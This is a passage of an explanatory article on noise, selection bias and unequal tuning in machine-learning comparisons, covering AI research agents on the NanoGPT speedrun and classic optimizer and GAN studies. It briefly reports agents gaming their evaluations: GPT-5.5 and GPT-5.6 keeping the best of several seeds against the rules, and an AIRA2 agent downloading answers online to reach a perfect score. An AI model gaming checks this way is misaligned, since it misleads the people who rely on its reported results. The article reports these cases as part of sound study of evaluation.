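The Prime Intellect experiment of May 2026 was more than ten times as large. Its two agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. They worked on the version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. It fixes the model and the data, so entrants can change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and a few other hyperparameters. The agents' 10,000 or so runs took about 14,000 hours on H200s, which are newer Nvidia GPUs than the H100.

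The standard Muon recipe needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. The agents then reached these step counts:

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First search, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First continuation | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Second continuation | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Human contestants had meanwhile lowered their own record to 2,990 steps, so the best agent finished 60 steps, or 2%, ahead. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the lead, because the contest accepts a record only if repeated runs support it. But the agents built on methods that human contestants had published, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In a separate stage where Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

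The agents kept adding components to their recipes and rarely tried removing any, so Prime Intellect had them do pruning rounds, removing one component at a time and training again. These rounds used about 5% of all runs. The most thorough one, which also retuned some hyperparameters, lowered Claude's step count by about 20, a third of its final lead over the human record. Some components had been making the recipe worse. A component can be added because of a lucky score, or it can help at first and become harmful once other parts change.

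The agents also rejected ideas too early. When they tested a new optimizer, they often kept the old learning rate and tuned only the settings specific to that optimizer. Prime Intellect suspects this is why the agents gave up on Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimizers, in the first search. Both agents' final recipes used SOAP for part of the network, which supports the suspicion, although they differed from the early recipes in many other ways. Codex sometimes stopped a run before its learning rate had come down, which can make a recipe look worse than it would have at the end.

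#### How stronger models handle noise

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models across 153 sessions, each with eight H200s and no internet access. The sessions started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it could not change.

| Model | Best step count | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
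|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the best models stood out mainly by how they ran and interpreted their experiments. The estimate of run-to-run noise in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 sessions, the agent measured the noise itself, and these sessions tended to rank near the top. In 42, it also found that two runs of the same recipe with the same seed give slightly different losses, because GPU calculations are not fully deterministic. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two recipes by testing them with the same seed, which takes no extra compute.

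Weaker models gave up on whole families of methods after one seed, or treated failures caused by their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 missed one useful method twice because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline results with three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising. They also retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the recipe worse individually but improved it together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

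The comparison of models is noisy too. Prime Intellect usually ran at least three sessions per model, picked the best after about 24 hours and continued only that one. At that point, two sessions of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead, but it worked for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9. The large differences in the table are convincing, but the order of models with similar scores is not.

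### How often is an agent's improvement real?

The rule of eight runs applies only when an agent claims a record. Between records, it relies on its own reading of single runs. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, checked such readings against logged results in eight agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun and in a set of chip-design tasks. They counted an improvement as real if the experiment beat the best result of that run so far:

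| How the agent read the result | Speedrun: share that were real | Chip design: share that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, the results that agents called improvements were much more likely to be real improvements than the other results, but about five out of six of them were not. Shi and colleagues explain that retraining the same configuration changes the loss more than most configuration changes do. In chip design, the results that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real than the others. The test is strict, because an agent may call a result an improvement when it beats a control run but not the overall best.

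False improvements also influenced what the agents tried next. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments, or 60%, built on an improvement that wasn't real. These experiments can still produce useful results, because an unhelpful change may do no harm and later experiments may add something that works. But the agent uses much of its budget to refine ideas it would have dropped after a second seed.

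Shi and colleagues also found agents deliberately repeating the mistake of seed 137. In another group of tasks, agents had ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, but in three of the four violations found, they had trained one recipe with several seeds and kept the best score.

How an agent spreads its trials over ideas also matters. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea took up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real gain. On the speedrun, 72% of the gain came from first attempts. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run. This association doesn't prove that trying new ideas caused the better results, since a stronger model might both try more new ideas and get better results. But it also held in 11 of 16 pairs of runs by the same model on the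 same task.

#### Luck in the code

When an agent writes the program for each idea, the code adds another source of noise, because two correct programs for the same idea can differ in many details and get different scores. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Implementation Lottery* on 31 tabular classification tasks. They fixed the description of each idea, had agents independently write several programs for it, and compared the program they selected with newly written ones for the same idea.

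The selected programs scored an average of 0.38 accuracy points higher under one way of running the agents and 0.45 higher under another. A researcher who judges an idea by the score of its best program would overstate the idea's benefit by about that much. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals of 0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12. A few tasks also strongly affected the averages. In one version of the analysis, removing a single task lowered the average advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01.

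Coding errors can produce much larger false gains than a lucky seed. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes agents that developed a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a computer game with random events. A new search method seemed to raise the program's rate of first places by 23.6 points. The method tested moves on copies of the game that included the state of the random-number generator, so the program could see what would really happen next. After the agents fixed this, the gain disappeared.

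The same project also had an ordinary case of selection bias. The agents saved many versions of the program and picked the best, which seemed to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points. On game seeds not used to choose it, it was 0.7 points worse.

### Many rough trials or fewer precise ones?

An agent with a fixed budget can score many candidates on a few examples each, or fewer candidates more precisely. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compared these options using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, scored them on a fixed selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also scored the results on 600 unseen examples.

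Most of the rewrites made the instruction worse. The first one often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When most rewrites are harmful, chance accounts for a large share of the apparent improvements.

The researchers then started the loop from an instruction that already worked well. They used two tasks, sorting questions by type (TREC) and sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77). The gains, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

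| Task | Selection examples | Gain according to the loop | Gain on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 examples, the loop reported a large gain where there was none. These results are averages over only four runs per setting, but the false part of the gain was still much larger with 16 examples when the researchers doubled the number of runs.

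The result is less clear when the total budget is fixed. GEPA, a program that improves instructions by analysing its failures, got the same number of evaluations whether the validation set had 16 examples or 256. With 16, it could try about ten times as many candidates, and it ended with a collection of 91, compared with 9. The real gain was 18.5 points on TREC and 3.7 on Banking77 with 16 examples, and 19.0 and 0.8 with 256. The many rough trials therefore found instructions about as good as the few precise ones. But with 16 examples, the validation score overstated the gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. With 256, it understated the gain by 1.9 points on TREC and overstated it by 3.7 on Banking77.

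MIPROv2, another program of this kind, draws up a fixed list of candidate instructions before it searches. The larger validation set gave a real gain of 11.4 points on TREC, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Precise scores helped more when the program could not use what a smaller set saved to generate extra candidates. All of these loops changed instructions rather than training code. A validation set of 16 examples is also far smaller than any in the speedrun.

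### Why did longer searches stop improving?

If agents mostly collected lucky results, a longer search might end with a worse model. Toledo and colleagues (2025) reported something like this for AIRA-dojo, an agent system from Meta that competes in old Kaggle contests. In *AIRA2*, a paper on the system's successor, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why.

AIRA2 keeps a collection of candidate programs and their scores. Eight agents, each with its own GPU, change or combine one or two earlier programs and submit the result. Better programs are more likely to be chosen as starting points. Because no agent waits for the others, eight GPUs run about eight times as many experiments as one.

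The researchers also changed how the system scores a program. They split the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. The agents never see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program calculates the scores. Previously, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 contests, with three runs per contest. They measured performance by percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the contest's leaderboard and 0 for last:

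| System | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

More trials helped, but with diminishing returns. After 72 hours, eight GPUs did no better than four, with standard errors of about 3.4 points. When every attempt started from scratch, eight GPUs levelled off at about 65, close to the result for one GPU that built on earlier programs. As in the calculations for random search, the best of many independent attempts improves only slowly as the number of attempts grows, while the full system could also improve the programs it had found.

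With self-reported scores, the system made no progress between 24 and 72 hours. Toledo and colleagues had seen longer searches produce worse results and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blame noisy evaluation. When each program gets its own validation split, an easy split or an error in the scoring code can make a poor program look good. In one case, a bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the split, which ended further progress because no correctly scored program could beat them.

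Their main evidence against memorised data is a comparison between choosing the final program by its score on the 10% of the data that guided the search and choosing it by its score on an untouched 10%. If the search had overfitted the first 10%, the programs chosen by that score should have done worse on the test data as the search went on. But test performance rose throughout, and choosing by the untouched 10% was only marginally better. Choosing the program with the best test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

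#### How well does this explain the earlier results?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Memorising the validation data would produce such a gap, but so would a noisy validation score, because it sometimes ranks a worse program first. The gap also overstates how much a better choice could have achieved, because the highest test score is partly luck.

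The AIRA2 experiment is stronger evidence because it reproduced the stalled progress and then removed the stall by changing only the evaluation. But the new evaluation fixed the data split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and used separate data for the final choice, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

Changing the split from program to program is probably only part of the explanation. When Schneider and colleagues drew a new validation set for each configuration in random searches, overtuning became only slightly more common overall. Faulty or selectively reported scores could do much more damage in AIRA2, because a program with a false high score also becomes a starting point for others. "Noise" in this explanation includes the agents' errors as well as random variation.

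The finding also covers only hidden labels and searches of up to three days. The agents saw each program's score but not the examples used to compute it. Bertran and colleagues restricted access in much the same way in their experiments, and ordinary agents did not overfit badly there either. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

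Hidden labels don't help when the answers are available elsewhere. The researchers also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read all the code by hand and found problems in 5 of the 11. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from the internet and used them to get a perfect score.

### Do agents choose better trials than people?

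An agent could also get more from its budget by choosing better experiments instead of running more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test described each experiment, and a second agent, the same in every session, wrote the code and ran it on one H100, with 40 GPU-hours per session. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task.

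Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it sets each model's average against the best human attempt at each task. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

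Models were still weak at judging whether a result was real. In the sessions Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured the run-to-run noise in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that noise. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely retrained a configuration with another seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom stopped a bad idea halfway, while the experts usually tested one change at a time.

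Running more trials did not make up for this. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about three times as many training runs when it did the whole job itself as when it only directed the coding agent, but its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when directing. Working alone, it also scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

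The submissions were mostly combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of them by novelty, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful sessions. Relying on known methods probably limits how badly the agents can overfit.

More thinking may help more than extra trials. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep working while it waited for results, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment was over. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the conditions for stopping it. The extra work made the model 1.38 times as efficient with computing time and raised the total cost by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

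## Is a new method better, or was it only tuned more than its baseline?

An untouched test set removes most of the luck from a winning score, but it does not make a comparison between two methods fair. Suppose a researcher runs 200 trials to tune a new method, trains the baseline once with its published settings, and scores both on fresh test images. If the new method scores higher, the researcher probably has a better network, but the improvement could come from the 200 trials rather than from the method.

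The earlier formula for the winner's lead gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, the true accuracies of their configurations have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the noise is 0.3 points. The best of 200 trials is then truly about 0.9 points better than an average configuration. If the baseline uses published settings that are only average for this dataset, the new method will show a gain of about 0.9 points on the test set despite having no advantage. Giving the baseline ten trials would shrink the gap to about 0.4 points, and giving it 200 would close it on average. Repeating the runs would remove a gain that came from a lucky seed but not this one, because the tuned network really is better.

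Published settings often work poorly on new tasks. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on eight tasks and looked for one configuration that worked well everywhere. Every configuration was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best configuration for that task.

### Methods that lost their lead

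The best-known case comes from language modelling. In 2016 two new designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and a network found by automated search (NAS), had beaten the LSTM, a design from 1997. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three with the same automatic tuner. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, on a standard collection of news text called the Penn Treebank. All the models have between 24 and 28 million weights:

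| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, came out ahead. Retraining the best configurations with other seeds suggested that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the Highway Network is clear but its lead over NAS is narrow. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the Highway Network by only 3.2, probably because the Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. Melis and colleagues consider such tuning nearly unavoidable when someone develops a new model. They also built the models somewhat differently, so tuning does not explain the whole improvement. An optional layer that compresses the network's output improved some versions by 2 to 5 points.

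The same experiments showed how much reusing settings tuned on another dataset can hurt a model's results. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights reached a perplexity of 76.3 on a second dataset, WikiText-2, with the settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. Tuning it on WikiText-2 lowered the perplexity to 65.9.

Image generators had a similar problem. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a network that produces images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven variants with the same network design and 100 random configurations per variant and dataset, which took about 6.85 GPU-years. They then trained each winner 50 times with new seeds. Their measure, the FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Three of the variants show how much the ranking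 depends on the dataset:

| Variant | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (the original method) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

WGAN GP was far behind the other two on handwritten digits (MNIST) and far ahead on faces (CelebA). Lucic and colleagues conclude that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a worse variant with a large tuning budget can beat a better one with a small budget. They report no evidence that any variant consistently beats the original. However, in their results WGAN was at least as good as the original on all four datasets and clearly better on two.

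Researchers were slow to change their methods after this finding. According to *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023), much of the GAN literature still relied on hand tuning, reported results from a single seed and did not state the tuning budget. That study trained over 25,000 GANs to compare learning-rate schedules under a fixed budget.

### The search space can decide the winner

Two methods can each get 100 trials and still be tuned unequally, because someone has to choose which hyperparameters to vary and over what range. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, using optimizers some of which include others as special cases.

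Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, so it becomes plain gradient descent when that fraction is zero. Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, also divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant ε. If ε is much larger than that measure, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and behaves like momentum. A perfectly tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than a perfectly tuned momentum optimizer.

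Several published comparisons had found the opposite. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp, gave worse image classifiers than simpler methods. Choi and colleagues reran one of these experiments, which trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They got the same result when they tuned only the initial learning rate, but all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error when they also tuned momentum and ε. They also repeated part of a 2019 optimizer benchmark, where Adam moved from behind the momentum optimizer to ahead of it once they tuned everything.

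Most researchers leave ε at its default of 10⁻⁸ because it was originally meant only to prevent division by zero. The best values Choi and colleagues found across four of the tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, the Adam variant NAdam reached a validation accuracy of 77.1% with ε = 9,475, compared with 76.5% for the best published result with standard image preparation. Even after tuning, optimizers still differed on some tasks. On a language-modelling task, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error.

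Widening the baseline's search space can also make its results worse. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW two search spaces, one entirely inside the other, and simulated a budget of 20 trials in each. The narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks. On ImageNet, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one for one network, and 22.0% and 23.6% for another. A researcher who tuned AdamW in the narrow space as the "new" method and in the broad space as the baseline would report an improvement of 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, even though the optimizer was the same.

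The goal of the tuning also matters. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW for an ImageNet classifier twice, with limits of 233,333 and 186,666 steps. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference barely distinguishable from run-to-run noise. If an inventor compares a fast new optimizer with a published run that was tuned for the lowest error under a generous step limit, the first 20% reduction in steps may come from the shorter schedule.

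Statisticians use multiverse analysis when a result depends on choices like these. They list the reasonable options for each choice, repeat the comparison under every combination, and report how often each method wins. For an optimizer comparison, the choices would include the hyperparameters to tune, their ranges, the learning-rate schedule and the number of trials. Choi and colleagues did a small version of this by widening the search space in stages. A full analysis needs a search for every method in every combination, so the computation required grows quickly, and researchers still have to judge which options are reasonable.

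### Expected validation performance

Comparing only the best score from each method hides how many trials each one needed. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting expected validation performance against the number of trials, n. Expected validation performance is the average best validation score a researcher would get from n random trials. Researchers can estimate the curve from trials they have already run, without any new training.

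Let F(v) be the probability that one random trial scores v or less. All n independent trials score v or less with probability F(v)^n. The probability that the best of them is exactly v is F(v)^n minus the probability that all n score below v. Now suppose a search has produced B scores, sorted from lowest to highest as x₁ to x_B. The share of scores at or below x_i is i/B, which serves as the estimate of F(x_i). The expected best of n trials is then the sum over all i of

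x_i × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n].

Take two invented methods with five trials each. The old one is steady, with accuracies of 93.0, 93.2, 93.4, 93.6 and 93.8%. The new one is sensitive to its settings and gets 88.0, 91.0, 92.5, 94.0 and 95.0%. For two trials, the weights on the five sorted scores are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The new method's expected best is 0.04 × 88.0 + 0.12 × 91.0 + 0.20 × 92.5 + 0.28 × 94.0 + 0.36 × 95.0 = 93.46%. The same sum for other budgets gives the middle columns of this table:

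| Trials | Old method | New method | Old method, corrected | New method, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.40 | 92.10 | 93.40 | 92.10 |
| 2 | 93.56 | 93.46 | 93.60 | 93.80 |
| 3 | 93.64 | 94.04 | 93.70 | 94.45 |
| 5 | 93.72 | 94.54 | 93.80 | 95.00 |

With the original formula, the old method is better with one or two trials, and the new one is better with three or more. A researcher who runs five trials of the new method and one of the old would typically report 95.0% against 93.4%, a gain of 1.6 points. With one trial each, the old method leads by 1.3 points on average.

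The corrected columns use the method from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula treats the five scores as if they were the only ones possible, so two draws can pick the same trial, which makes the expected best score too low on average. The corrected formula averages the best score over every set of n different trials. Across the ten possible pairs of the five trials, the average best score is 93.6 for the old method and 93.8 for the new one, so the correction reverses the ranking at a budget of two trials. In the paper's simulations, based on two news classifiers with 25 trials each, the original formula put the worse classifier ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

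Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an estimate can be right on average and still vary too much to be useful. They ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of these trials to see which classifier looked better. The corrected formula led them to pick the worse classifier more often than the original did, so they still recommend the original.

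The choice between the two formulas matters mainly when the budget n is close to the number of trials run. With 100 trials per classifier, the curves from both formulas looked almost the same. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by running many more trials than the largest budget on the curve. When the formulas favor different methods, as they do at two trials in the example, there is too little data to tell which method is better.

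Dodge, Card and colleagues used the method to compare logistic regression with a convolutional network on a task that sorts film reviews into five classes, running 50 trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, and the network was better after that. They also plotted curves against training time for three ways of representing words in a review classifier. Simple word vectors were best for training times under two hours, features from a frozen pretrained model for roughly six hours to a day, and fine-tuning that model for around ten days. A paper could therefore truthfully report any of the three as the best, depending on how much training time it allowed.

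The curve can also be used to roughly estimate a tuning budget that a paper didn't disclose. For one published result, by one estimate, random search would need about 18 GPU-days to match the reported score.

The formula assumes independent random trials, so it does not apply to searches in which earlier scores guide later trials. The curve uses validation scores, so part of each rise comes from luck, and more of it does for noisier methods. The curve also depends on the search space, so a different range for the learning rate would give a different curve.

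### Which settings need retuning for each method

To help researchers design a fair comparison, Google's tuning guide sorts hyperparameters into three types. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The researcher must tune a nuisance hyperparameter separately for every value of the scientific one, because its best value may change with it. A fixed hyperparameter stays the same throughout, so the conclusion holds only for that value.

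In the opening example, the presence of the new layer is the scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter. The researcher tuned the learning rate with the layer but not without it, so the comparison mixed the effect of the layer with the effect of the learning rate. A fair test would train both networks with the same five learning rates and compare the best result from each.

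An experiment by Dahl and colleagues shows how a small change to a network can upset its best settings. They trained a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with two optimizers, Nesterov momentum and AdamW, and tuned the learning rate for each. They then changed the stride in the last block of the network, meaning how far its filters move between positions. These are the test errors:

| Optimizer | Standard network | Changed stride |
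|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |

Without warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, the new stride seems to ruin Nesterov's results and make AdamW the better choice. With warmup, Nesterov is best on both networks. Someone who judged the new stride by the first two rows alone would reject it, although it did no harm with a suitable learning-rate schedule.

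Retuning every setting for every comparison takes too much compute, so researchers need to know which settings matter. Wen and colleagues changed the settings of the Muon optimizer one at a time on a model with 130 million parameters. The best recipe had a loss of 3.296. Changing ε from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²⁵ gave 3.297, which is no real change. A wrong value for the learning rate decay gave 3.334, and using a third of the best learning rate for the weights that Muon leaves to Adam gave 3.309. A researcher with few trials could fix ε and use the trials to tune the other settings. But a setting that barely matters for one method can be crucial for another, as ε was for Adam.

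### A contest with equal tuning rules

The main evidence for a new optimizer usually comes from the paper that introduces it, and its writers choose the baseline. Dahl and colleagues point out that the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results. In response, they created AlgoPerf, a contest in which entrants try to make their own methods win under common rules.

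They argue that a training method without a way of choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. An entrant therefore submits the method together with a search space, and the same space must serve for every task. The contest has eight main tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation, and a target validation score for each. In the main division, the organizers score an entry on a task as follows:

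1. They draw five configurations from the entrant's search space and train each one on the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs.
2. They record how long the fastest of the five takes to reach the target.
3. They repeat this in five separate studies with different seeds and take the median time.

A second division allows no outside tuning. The time an entry spends adjusting its own settings counts as training time, and entries get three times the time limit. The organizers also ran altered versions of several tasks, which entrants could not see in advance, to discourage them from fitting their search space to the known tasks.

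*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams. In the main division, a version of the optimizer Shampoo trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW, and four other entries scored higher than the baseline. In the division without tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat its baseline, training about 8% faster. It was also about 10% faster than the main division's baseline, which had five tuning trials per study, on the seven tasks that both could train.

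This is stronger evidence for Shampoo than an inventor's own comparison, because the baseline had the same five trials and the organizers measured the results. But the advantage was uneven. Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. The 28% average also treats a failed entry as if it had reached the target at the time limit, so it doesn't reflect how badly the entry failed. None of the tasks involved training a general language model, the use that most interests optimizer designers now.

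The rules give every team five official trials, but they don't limit the work a team does beforehand to choose its search space. A team could have run thousands of private trials to decide which ranges to submit. Dahl and colleagues accept this because they think private tuning does no harm if the resulting method works on new tasks. Scoring everything took about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines.

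### Recent optimizer comparisons for language models

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care and found that the fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply the gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately. Their advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also warn against comparing unfinished runs, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and which of two optimizers is ahead can change when it does.

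Optimizer comparisons commonly use the same values for the settings that the optimizers share. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and four Muon variants on models with 210 and 720 million parameters. Every optimizer has the same weight decay and learning-rate schedule, and the Muon variants use Muon's configuration except for the parts specific to each variant. This is a reasonable test of whether a variant can replace Muon without further tuning. It does not show which optimizer is best after tuning, because the best value of a shared setting can differ between optimizers.

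Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tuned AdamW and Muon separately, with 23 configurations of each on every task. The tasks were two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a small image classifier on two datasets. After choosing the best configurations, they trained each with five new seeds and used the test set once. They compared the average validation loss over the course of training, first after the same amount of data and then after the same training time:

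| Task | Muon's gain at equal data | Muon's gain at equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 17.7 million | 3.3% | −7.0% |
| Language model, 33.6 million | 4.5% | −3.4% |
| Images, balanced classes | 17.0% | 19.7% |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 22.4% | 22.3% |

At equal data, Muon beat AdamW in every comparison and had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. At equal time, AdamW won on both language models. Each Muon step involves several matrix multiplications, and the optimizer took 56 to 70% of training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW. The step-counting version of the NanoGPT speedrun corresponds to the equal-data column, so an optimizer can hold the record there even if its steps are slow.

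The equal-time comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Muon. Akhtar and colleagues reused the configurations they had chosen for the equal-data comparison. Muon processed data at 34 to 47% of AdamW's speed, so when AdamW finished, Muon was less than halfway through its schedule and its learning rate had not yet come down. A Muon run planned for the shorter time might have done better. The models and the code were also small-scale, and Akhtar and colleagues note that larger models can make Muon's overhead per step much smaller.

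### Equal trials or equal compute?

The most common rule for fair tuning is to give every method the same number of trials. This rule is easy to apply and check, and it suits a researcher who can run many trials in parallel and cares little about how much compute they use. It also favors methods with few hyperparameters over those with many, which Lucic and colleagues consider fair because practitioners also find methods with many hyperparameters harder to tune.

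Equal trials favour slow methods, however. In the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, 23 trials of Muon took roughly two to three times as much computing time as 23 trials of AdamW. For the same computing time, AdamW could have had about 49 to 68 trials. To see how much the size of the tuning budget mattered, they drew random subsets of the 23 configurations and calculated how much worse the best of each subset was than the best of all 23:

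| Trials | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Ten trials of AdamW take about as long as three to five of Muon. With that much tuning time, AdamW is within 0.1% of its best result, while Muon is at least 1.7% short of its own. This hardly matters on the image tasks, where Muon leads by 17 to 22% at equal data, but it could remove a large part of Muon's 3 to 4% lead on the language models. These shortfalls come from one set of candidate configurations scored with one seed, so other search ranges could give quite different numbers.

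Equal compute is the better rule for choosing a method on a fixed budget, because a researcher pays for GPU-hours, not trials. But the result then depends on how efficient the code is. A new method with a slow first implementation trains more slowly and gets fewer trials, so the rule may reject an idea that would win after a few weeks of engineering. Neither rule accounts for knowledge from earlier work. Researchers have used AdamW for years and know a good narrow range for its settings, while the inventor of a new method may have to guess.

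The most convincing evidence that one method is inherently better than another is a comparison in which both have had enough trials for their curves to level off. The choice of rule then makes little difference, and a small budget can't explain why one method did worse. To support a claim about practical use, a researcher can plot expected validation performance against GPU-hours and report the budgets at which each method performs better.

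### Do cheap trials lead to fairer baselines?

Researchers now have much less excuse for leaving baselines untuned, at least on small models, because training has become cheap. In May 2024, giving a NanoGPT baseline 200 trials would have taken 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $4,100 at that year's prices. At the speed of the May 2026 record, the same 200 trials take 36 GPU-hours, or about $125. If a researcher has already run 200 trials of a new method that trains at a similar speed, running 200 for the baseline costs no more than that.

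Researchers have an incentive not to tune the baseline, because tuning it shrinks the improvement they can report. Faster training lets those who tune only the new method run more trials on it, which widens the gap in tuning. If a researcher runs 2,000 trials of the new method instead of 200 and leaves the baseline at its defaults, the false gain in the opening calculation rises from 0.9 to 1.1 points.

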